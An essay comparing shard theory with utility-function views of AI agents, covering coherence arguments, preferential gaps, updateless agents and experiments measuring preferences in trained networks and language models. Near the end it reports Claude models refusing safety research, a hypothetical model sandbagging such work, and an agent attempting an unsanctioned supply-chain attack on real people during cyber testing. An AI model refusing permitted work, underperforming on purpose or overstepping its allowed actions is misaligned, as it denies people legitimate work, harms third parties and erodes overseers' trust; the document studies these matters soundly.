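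Ngo thinks shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Another commenter complained of a "big hole in the middle" of shard theory, with almost nothing about how rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. His argument about dogs and diamonds skips it by starting with shards that can already foresee what they stand to gain.

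### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains in more detail how separate motives could gain by merging. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that a committee of utility maximizers could avoid exploitation without being a utility maximizer itself. He changed his mind because his earlier model let the members trade but not sign contracts.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

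| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two, but they prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other.

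Now suppose John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. If each switch happens on ten evenings, David gains 20 from the first and loses 10 from the second, while John loses 10 from the first and gains 20 from the second. Overall, ten mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, and the number of anchovy evenings hasn't changed.

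The contract is bad for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common. With 30 swaps from anchovy to pepperoni instead of ten, he gains 20 and loses 30. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by using a random draw when David signs to determine whether he gives up his veto. If he gives it up with probability 1/3, the expected number of those swaps is ten again.

They argue that the trick works whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. If a group's preferences lack this pattern, a utility function fits them. So a group can gain from another contract unless it already has the preferences of a utility maximizer or the bargaining breaks down.

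Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several problems with it. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both. They ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer, a training process or the like sets their preferences in advance. If they think ahead when they trade, the value of a mushroom pizza will depend on how much time they have left to exchange it for sausage, so the contract has to cover such changes too.

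The argument also applies to markets. According to Wentworth and Lorell, most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximizer. If those economists are right, somebody could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Few people have done so, perhaps because such contracts are expensive to design and explain, and shards would face similar difficulties.

Shards are also worse at keeping contracts than John and David are. When no Oreo is in sight, the snack shard has little influence over any agreement the agent makes. Once the agent sees one, the fitness shard is weaker than the snack shard, so something else has to enforce the terms. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule could solve this problem, but most people can only make resolutions.

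### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects an earlier step in the argument. Researchers often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley checked the cited theorems and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and others like it don't concern worse strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern worse strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

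Completeness is the axiom that shards are most likely to violate. An agent can lack a strict preference between two things because it is indifferent, or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. The household robot could have a preferential gap between juice and books, because it may have no part that compares the two.

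An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose the robot has no preference between a full carton of juice and a book, or between the book and a half-empty carton, but prefers the full carton to the half-empty one. It might swap the full carton for the book, then the book for the half-empty carton, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Unlike in an ordinary money pump, its preferences didn't force it to make these swaps. Thornley points out that the robot can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

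This policy never makes the robot choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the robot has turned down A, and the policy now rules out B because the robot prefers A to B. If the only other option is C, which the robot likes less than B, then by transitivity it also prefers A to C. Both remaining options are worse than A, so a robot that knew they were coming would never have turned A down.

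One reader who commented on Thornley's 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable and thought the title plainly wrong, because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. That dispute is partly about the word "coherence". Thornley's argument is compatible with the pizza contract. Thornley shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid certain losses, and Wentworth and Lorell show that such an agent may still be missing gains. If John and David followed Thornley's policy, they would never end up with a pizza they both like less than one they gave up, but they would still eat ten mushroom pizzas that could have been pepperoni.

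Thornley has a practical reason to care about gaps in an agent's preferences. In an entry for an alignment contest, he proposed using incomplete preferences to build an agent that lets people shut it down. If agents tend to fill in these gaps, as Wentworth and Lorell expect, his proposal needs some way to stop them.

### What coherence costs

An agent might also have more valuable uses for its effort than making itself coherent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the claim that very capable AI systems will satisfy all the axioms because others could exploit them if they didn't.

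Nobody has found an argument of this kind that works for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates the axiom may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. That may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will lose anything.

The other axioms do protect an agent against money pumps, but Bales doubts that the protection is much use. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods involved. Exploiters in real life usually lie, make threats or know more than their victims, and a perfectly coherent agent is no safer from these tactics. Company boards face stiff competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer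 Z to X, a board made up of the three will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Making an agent's preferences coherent also takes effort that could have gone into teaching it something else, such as how the stock market works. And with a detailed enough model of the world, maximizing expected utility takes more computation than any agent can perform. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably not fully satisfy the axioms, but he thinks they will come closer than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and in those where someone is likely to exploit them. He also suspects, unlike Thornley, that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how AI systems will behave.

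Pope said on AXRP that he once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them and sign every useful insurance contract. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. To give each shard its proper weight, the agent would have to predict every situation it might be in and work out which shards would be active there. If situations differ in only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million of them, and with 50 features there are about a quadrillion. An agent that predicts its future badly will also give its shards the wrong weights.

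Pope's objection works against a utility function that covers everything, which is what Dai had in mind. It is much weaker against Turner's version, because the dog-and-diamond agent doesn't have to consider a million situations to notice that it daydreams at work. An agent could resolve its ten most harmful conflicts and leave the rest alone.

AI Impacts finds some pressure toward coherence in any agent that already has goals, but similarly thinks the reformed agent will probably resemble the original with fewer conflicts. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), which draws on shard theory, makes a related claim about animals. Evolution favoured friendship and play because they helped animals reproduce, yet mammals value them for their own sake. In this view, the need to avoid self-defeating choices affects how an animal acts on such values but doesn't replace them with a single ranking.

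### What would the agent pass on?

Like an agent that builds a successor, an agent that rewrites itself has to approve of the change by its present standards. Bales shows how this can make coherence unattractive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences has to drop or reverse at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent regards as paying to make things worse.

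Some values may also be easier to pass on than others. In a discussion with Byrnes, one critic compared an AI that wants more people to live with an AI that only objects to committing murder itself. The first AI will want its successor to save lives too, but the second has no such reason to build a successor that objects to murder, because its successor's murders wouldn't be its own. If this is right, repeated self-modification should favour values about how the world turns out over values about the agent's own conduct, which would move the agent some way toward a utility function over outcomes.

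Another participant replied by describing an honest and loyal AI whose developers ask it to build a successor with the same integrity, and to tell them if it won't really try. An AI that valued integrity would do as they asked or admit that it wouldn't. The critic agreed, but noted that this result depended partly on the developers' instructions. Byrnes suggested an intermediate case, an AI that wants people to remain in control of their affairs the whole time. The AI could easily pass this value on because the value doesn't mention the AI. But the value concerns what happens along the way as well as how things end, so a utility function over final states couldn't express it.

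### Deciding before the coin lands

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, thinks an agent that can modify itself has a reason to give up one of the axioms. As far as he knows, every argument for utility functions assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once its observations rule them out.

The money pump for the independence axiom shows where the assumption comes in. Suppose someone prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, like many of the people Allais had in mind, but also prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. There is a 34% chance that a game will take place. A lever sets the prize to either a certain $2,400 or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and it starts on the certain $2,400. Before learning whether the game will take place, the person pays a cent to move the lever, because this turns a 34% chance of $2,400 into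 a 33% chance of $2,500. If they then learn that the game will take place, they pay another cent to move it back, because they prefer the certain $2,400. They end up one or two cents poorer than if they had left the lever alone.

An *updateless* agent chooses a whole policy before the draw and sticks to it. It pays one cent to move the lever and leaves it there, so the money pump fails even though the agent's preferences violate independence.

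Such agents can do better in other cases too. Suppose someone tosses a coin and asks the agent for $50 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay the agent $1 million, provided they predict that it would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails and considers only the world it is in will refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that could rewrite itself before the toss would therefore make itself pay on tails.

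This example alone doesn't count against utility functions, since the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, and Dai's updateless decision theory usually has the same form. Garrabrant claims that an updateless agent may have a utility function but doesn't need one. One participant in the discussion replied that such an agent makes only one decision, so that decision has nothing else to be coherent with. They thought a good theory would still need some notion of coherence, and that expected utility was no more of a mistake than updatelessness.

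Garrabrant doesn't expect trained systems to be updateless at first, but he thinks they might quickly become updateless if they understand their own workings and can easily modify themselves. Turner expects shards to merge under the same condition. The same ability could therefore either lead an agent to adopt a utility function or remove its reason to have one.

For example, the dog shard and the diamond shard might agree to toss a fair coin between their plans, because that seems fairer to them than following either plan for certain. Garrabrant allows for agents that strictly prefer such a coin toss to both plans. No weighted sum of dogs and diamonds ranks the coin toss above both plans. If $w$ is exactly 2/3, the coin toss ties with both, and at any other weight one of the plans beats it.

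In 2025 Ngo proposed treating an intelligent agent as a lasting coalition of smaller agents that cooperate without merging into one. One of his reasons is that a weighted sum rewards members who exaggerate. With $w$ = 1/4, the diamond plan beats the dog plan by 6.5 to 5.25. If the dog shard reports that every dog is worth ten times as much, the dog plan wins by 18.75 to 17.75. A coalition therefore needs a decision procedure that gives its members no reason to lie, and it may need to keep that procedure for as long as the members have separate aims. Pope described human values similarly on AXRP, as more like "negotiated coalitions than single, final, end objectives".

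Ngo's proposal is still a sketch, and it applies to shards only if they can make reports. If a shard is a few thousand rules about candy, it can't exaggerate on purpose, though reinforcement could still favour whichever rules affect the agent's decisions most strongly.

### What does training select for?

Training could make an agent coherent before the agent has any need to reform itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in a reply to Shah's post, years after Shah had argued there that every policy maximizes some utility function. Yudkowsky said the post missed how the argument for coherence works in practice. If an AI is trained on later outcomes, he argued, training will penalize strategies that go round in circles, like those of an agent caught in a money pump. Natural selection did the same to animals, so they mostly behave as if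 they had ranked desires. Some utility function over histories would assign high utility to going round in circles, but that doesn't change what training selects.

Byrnes answered that this argument makes two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that an agent which cares about outcomes will become coherent and possibly dangerous as it grows more competent. Shah's point was that the second claim isn't enough without the first. Byrnes accepted that training could make an agent care about outcomes, and that developers already train AIs on whether they complete a task. But he saw this as a disputable prediction about what developers will do, not something that follows from coherence.

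Byrnes illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers who trade in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they love seeing prices of 69 or 666, so their market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another participant objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who behaved coherently. Byrnes replied that a market removes people who don't care about money, but the question about AI is whether anything similar will remove values that aren't about outcomes.

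Both of them can be right about the household robot. If its trainers give it 1 point for delivering any item to any room and subtract 0.1 for each swap, swapping only loses points, and training will discourage it, as Yudkowsky says. If they instead give 1 point for juice in the kitchen and 1 point for a book in the study, with the same penalty for swaps, three rounds of swapping earn 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 points, while keeping the book earns 3. Training will then strengthen the habit that looked like a money pump. Training removes the incoherence that lowers reward, and what counts as incoherence depends on what the trainers grade.

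We also can't tell from a high score what produced it. In their 2025 behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat motivations as patterns in an AI's computation that gain influence when they lead to behaviour that training favours. Selection on behaviour can't favour a planner that calculates how to get 5.4 points over a pair of shards that gets 5.4 points by habit, because both score the same. Something else has to determine which one training produces, such as which is easier for training to find.

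Variety in training could also break the tie. If the machines charge a different price every day, a robot that swaps out of habit will sometimes pay more than the swap is worth, while a planner will check the price. The habit can do as well as the planner only by becoming sensitive to prices, which makes it more like a planner. This is a reason to expect agents trained on long and varied tasks to compare outcomes more explicitly, though only the kinds of outcome that those tasks involve.

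### A bad choice of utility function

Dai worried that shards might make a mistake if they merge. A single shard isn't necessarily clever or rational, and Turner's safeguard covers only the consequences that the shards can foresee. Suppose the agent also has a friendship shard, which is inactive while the other two compromise on a sum of dogs and diamonds that gives friends no weight. By the time the friendship shard is active again and could object, the agent may have stopped making decisions by shards.

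A shard agent can keep revising its values as new situations activate different shards. An agent with an explicit utility function generally has a reason to protect that function and to build successors that share it, because a future self with a different function would achieve less by the standard of the current one. Some writers regard this stability as the main attraction of utility functions, though it would also preserve the mistake about friends.

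Dai also argued that the utility function might serve the AI's shards well and still be bad for people, since nothing ensures that the AI has the same shards as a human, or has them in the same relative strengths. Competitive pressure might also push shard-based AIs to behave more like optimizers before they were ready, or to build more competitive and more dangerous rivals. Dai compared this to people's difficulty in stopping their own AI arms race. Under such pressure, an AI would have to choose its shards' weights in a hurry, with less time to notice which shards it had left out.

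## What do measurements of trained systems show?

Arguments about whether shards would merge rest on the assumption that trained networks contain something like shards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), from a project that Turner supervised, was an early attempt to look for them. It examined a network that searches mazes for cheese. The researchers behind the coin experiment had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

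Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using only three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the layout of the maze affects which goal the network pursues. One of these distances was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

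The effect of straight-line distance is odd for an agent that weighs cheese against the effort of getting it, because the agent can't walk through walls. It fits a cheese shard that activates when cheese is close by in the picture. But a scoring agent that estimated walking distance from straight-line distance would behave the same way, so this result is only weak evidence for context-bound influences.

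Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. It has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers tracked the cheese's location. To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour, the researchers overwrote them with the numbers the network produced for a second maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mostly, though not entirely, by carrying the location of the cheese.

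Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this depth to 5.5 was often enough to steer the network to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. In 13 × 13 mazes, a typical move along the direct route to the chosen square had a probability of about 0.65 with one channel edited and about 0.70 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

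Finally, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's internal numbers for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference while the network ran. Across 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely at the fork. Adding a similar set of numbers for the corner drew the network to the corner, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other. We would expect these results if one influence drew the network towards the cheese and another drew it towards the corner.

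None of this shows that the agent represents a utility, since the 11 channels record where the cheese is and not how good it would be to reach it. An agent that scored outcomes would also need to record the cheese's location. Subtracting the cheese numbers often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding them didn't make the agent more likely to move towards it.

### Choosing between sentences

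Researchers who study language models have mostly asked them to choose between written descriptions of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 such descriptions, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

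They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The gap between the utilities of $x$ and $y$ then has mean $d=\mu_x-\mu_y$ and, if the two vary independently, variance $s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$. The model prefers $x$ with probability

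$$\Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a parrot has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

This fit could easily have failed, because it uses only two numbers per outcome to account for all 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so they couldn't improve a bad fit by splitting an outcome in two. They found that as models grew, the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit more accurately, and preference cycles became rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

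Larger models were also more consistent about gambles. The utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its possible results. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

These results are good evidence that the models answer as if they had a utility function over a list of sentences, but they don't show where the ranking came from. A model that had learned from its training text how good or bad people generally consider each outcome would also give consistent answers, and its answers would become more consistent as it learned more. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suspect overlapping training text is the reason.

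The method can also hide an influence that depends on context. Some models kept giving the same answer to a question, "A" or "B", whichever order the outcomes were in. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders, which turned them into a 50–50 split, and recorded the model as close to indifferent. Averaging the household robot's choices over the kitchen and the study in this way would make it look indifferent between juice and books, even though it has a firm preference in each room.

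Mazeika and colleagues have a reasonable defence of averaging. It made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other comparisons, and an unsure model tended to favour the same letter every time. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". They conclude that a model expresses indifference by always picking one letter when it has to choose. However, a weak shard for the letter "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the influences for the two outcomes nearly cancelled. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

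They did test several other changes of context, mainly on GPT-4o and a smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities hardly changed. So if these models have influences that only some contexts activate, the tested changes didn't activate any that had much effect on the utilities for this list of outcomes.

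### What happens when a model can decline to choose?

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was a calculation that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived it by fitting a curve to the model's utilities for saving different numbers of people from each country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing the model to choose contributed to this result.

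Researchers asked GPT-4o to compare every pair among 11 countries on a five-answer scale whose middle answer was "No preference". It chose the middle answer for every pair. When the researchers removed that answer and kept the other four, the model again ranked some countries above others. They concluded that the model's answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked.

The experiment shows that a forced choice can make an agent seem to have a preference it wouldn't otherwise express, but this doesn't fully explain a rate of ten to one. A model that valued all lives equally and favoured Japan only to break ties would choose two Americans over one Japanese person. The ratio came from a fitted curve, which is less direct than asking the model to make that choice. Khan and colleagues averaged answers on a scale and didn't calculate exchange rates. Training may also have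 taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal whenever it can, in which case the middle answer is no more revealing than the forced one.

"No preference" is also ambiguous, because it could mean indifference or what Thornley calls a preferential gap. His test of making one option slightly better would help tell them apart. A model that values lives equally should stop answering "No preference" when one country has ten people to save and the other has eleven. If it kept giving that answer, it would have a preferential gap, and no utility function over lives could represent its answers.

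Forced choices can't distinguish a gap in a model's preferences from indifference, because both would look like a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless count decisiveness in these choices as a sign that preferences are complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered. A model could score perfectly on that measure by following instructions, whether or not it had any view about the options.

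Khan and colleagues found similar problems with questions unrelated to saving lives. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a second experiment, models compared job application letters written to express different cultural values. Their preferences shifted when the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers coach, and shifted most when it asked them to explain their reasoning before giving a rating.

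This need not contradict the stability that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because the two groups asked about different things. A kayak and an asteroid strike differ so much that a small effect from the format won't reverse the choice between them, while almost anything could change the choice between two letters that differ only in tone. In terms of the two accounts, a utility function fits well where outcomes differ a lot, and influences that depend on context become visible where they don't.

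### Do the fitted scores affect anything?

The as-if result also holds for models newer than those of 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and never less than 88.9%. The models also passed tests for transitivity.

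The same study then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and found that the models' preferences did not work as incentives. This is a problem for the view that the models represent the fitted scores as a utility. If a model computed these scores and used them to decide what to do, higher-scoring outcomes should motivate it more. The result doesn't affect the narrower claim that models answer questions about which outcome is better as if they had a utility function.

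Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, and these models named something else in a large minority of cases.

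Economists commonly worry about evidence of this kind because what people say they prefer differs from what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in answer to general questions with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the difference depends on how researchers ask for the preferences.

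*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addresses the worry by having models perform the tasks they choose. Twenty models from ten providers picked between pairs of tasks, and all 20 had similar preferences. Among questions, they favoured ones that involved explaining concepts or troubleshooting. These choices determined what the models did next, unlike a choice between a kayak and a parrot, so they are better evidence about behaviour. They are still evidence only of as-if utility, because a stable ranking of tasks could come from a score that the model computes or from many separate habits.

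Researchers have to look inside a model to find a represented utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The networks therefore contain information about utility, but a probe can't show that they use it.

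*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks, then trained a probe to predict those utilities from the models' activity at the end of each task description. The researchers checked the probe on a separate run with different tasks, and used a second program that read only the text to see how much a task's content could explain. Pushing a model's activity along the direction the probe had found changed the model's choices. That makes this direction a much better candidate for a represented utility than one that a probe can only read.

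But the sign of the probe's response flips when a prompt gives the model an evil persona. The model seems to use the same internal direction to evaluate tasks whichever character it is playing. Neither account in its simplest form predicts this. There is something like a common scale, as a utility theorist would expect, but the context determines where a task falls on it, as a shard theorist would expect.

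*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar mixture at the level of individual neurons. Some neurons are involved both when a model expresses values by default and when a prompt tells it which values to express, while others are involved in only one of these cases. Amplifying either kind made the model express the value more, but the shared neurons often had the larger effect. These results show that the neurons can influence which values a model expresses, but testing whether the model normally depends on them requires switching them off.

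### Testing the axioms and training for them

One way to measure coherence is to fit a utility function and report how well it predicts decisions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, instead tested models on each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and counted how many decisions satisfied them. Models that reason in writing before answering did consistently better than models that answer immediately, many of which failed basic requirements.

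When one of the reasoning models, Qwen-3-4B, had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, it nearly always took whichever had the higher average payoff. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so it beats a guaranteed $5. In these short problems with stated probabilities, the model behaved as if it were maximizing money, but this may mostly show that it can do the arithmetic. Some of the tests also gave the model an explicit goal, and a model that pursues the goal in its instructions will look coherent even if it has no preferences of its own.

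Tak and colleagues also tried to make the models emotional, either by describing an emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern for that emotion to the model's internal activity. Both methods modestly lowered the scores on the axioms, and stronger versions lowered them more. A prompt that described mild fear stopped the model from gambling entirely. Adding the fear pattern made it more cautious, but it still gambled more when the payoff was better.

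In the example that Tak and colleagues give for the prompt, the model reasons that it should gamble, notes that the user wants it to show fear, and declines the gamble for that reason. A single goal of doing what the user wants would explain this without a fear shard. The injected pattern is more interesting for shard theory because it changes the model's activity directly, and it also made the written reasoning sound frightened. Economists, however, often treat an emotion as part of a person's state and give each state its own utility function. The small drop in axiom scores suggests that this approach would describe most, but not all, of what fear did.

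Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using such tests in training. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) starts from representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if the choices fit some objective. Each theorem yields a penalty that is zero when a model's answers are coherent and grows as they become less so. The penalty can be computed without knowing the right answers, because it depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

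With probabilities, the penalty is the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. Let $p(E_i)$ be the model's probability for event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on it, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. The penalty is

$$L(p)=\max_b\,\min_\omega\,\sum_i b_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the ways things could turn out and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if $E_i$ happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The bettor stakes half a unit against each. Whatever the weather, the bettor collects 0.55 and pays out 0.5, so the penalty is 0.05.

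For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem about shopping that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Suppose the household robot has $5 to spend. When a carton of juice costs $1 and a book costs $2, it buys one carton and two books. When the prices are swapped, it buys two cartons and one book. Each time it spends all $5, although the other basket would cost only $4. If the robot always prefers having more, no utility function fits both purchases. To remove the contradiction, we have to count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

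Now suppose the robot made the first purchase in the study and the second in the kitchen. Each purchase is coherent on its own, so the robot incurs a penalty only if the trainers compare the two rooms. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that a weather forecaster and a retirement planner should agree. A model with a separate set of preferences for each role would then incur no penalty. Testing across roles would instead push it towards a single utility function. So this method could produce either kind of agent, depending on how the trainers group the questions.

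Existing measurements suggest that the grouping matters. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and scored above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's measure of consistency, better than people in comparable experiments. In another experiment, from 2025, giving models specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially lowered their consistency. The high scores are weaker evidence of consistency than they look, because a model dividing a few budgets between only two goods has few chances to contradict itself.

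A model that incurred no penalty would answer as if it had a utility function, but many utility functions could fit its answers. In the first version of the paper, Andrews wrote that the theorem guarantees "existence, not identification". The penalties also don't measure whether an objective is good or terrible, so Andrews presents them as an addition to other training signals.

### Errors on long tasks

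Most of these tests use a single question and a short answer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how models fail when they work for longer. They ran models repeatedly on the same task and split the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. An agent with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, so its error should be mostly bias, while a muddled agent's error should be mostly variance.

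For squared errors, the split is

$$\text{average error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose a robot should deliver ten cartons. If it delivers seven in every run, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it delivers seven in half the runs and thirteen in the other half, its average squared error is still 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In every task and frontier model they measured, this share grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will remove incoherence.

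This counts against the idea that today's agents steadily pursue one wrong goal through a long task. It is weaker evidence against utility functions in general, because an agent with one may still act differently from run to run when it values several courses of action equally or makes mistakes.

Variance also doesn't show that an agent has shards. The household robot always takes juice in the kitchen and a book in the study, so repeated runs in either room would show no variance. Shards could contribute to variance if a small random difference early in a task led the agent into a situation that activated different shards. But ordinary slips also accumulate over a long task, and the split doesn't distinguish between these causes. A better test would group the runs by the situations the agent passed through. If shards are responsible, much of the variance should disappear within each group.

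### When behaviour depends on the setting

Language models sometimes treat a task differently because of its purpose. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that two Claude models often refused to do safety research, but found no confirmed sabotage of it.

A model that objected less openly might just do the work badly. For example, a hypothetical coding model with ethical doubts about some safety research might complete 16% of a set of hard tasks when told they are capabilities research, but only 10% when told the same tasks are safety research.

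A shard theorist could say that the description of the task activates an influence against doing it well. But a single utility function would explain the gap just as easily if the outcomes it ranks include what the work is for. Suppose the model assigns a value of 5 to finishing an item in most research, but only 1 in research it has doubts about. If the effort needed for a hard item lowers utility by 3, the model will finish the item in the first case and give up in the second. Similarly, a pacifist might do poor work in a weapons factory, and we wouldn't infer that the pacifist has no consistent values.

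Knowing how the gap developed would be more useful to shard theory. If it grew during reinforcement learning, a shard theorist should be able to find the rewards that widened it.

A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. There were 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the technical report as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious one, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that the target uses. It opened an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept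 its changes.

The technical report left uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

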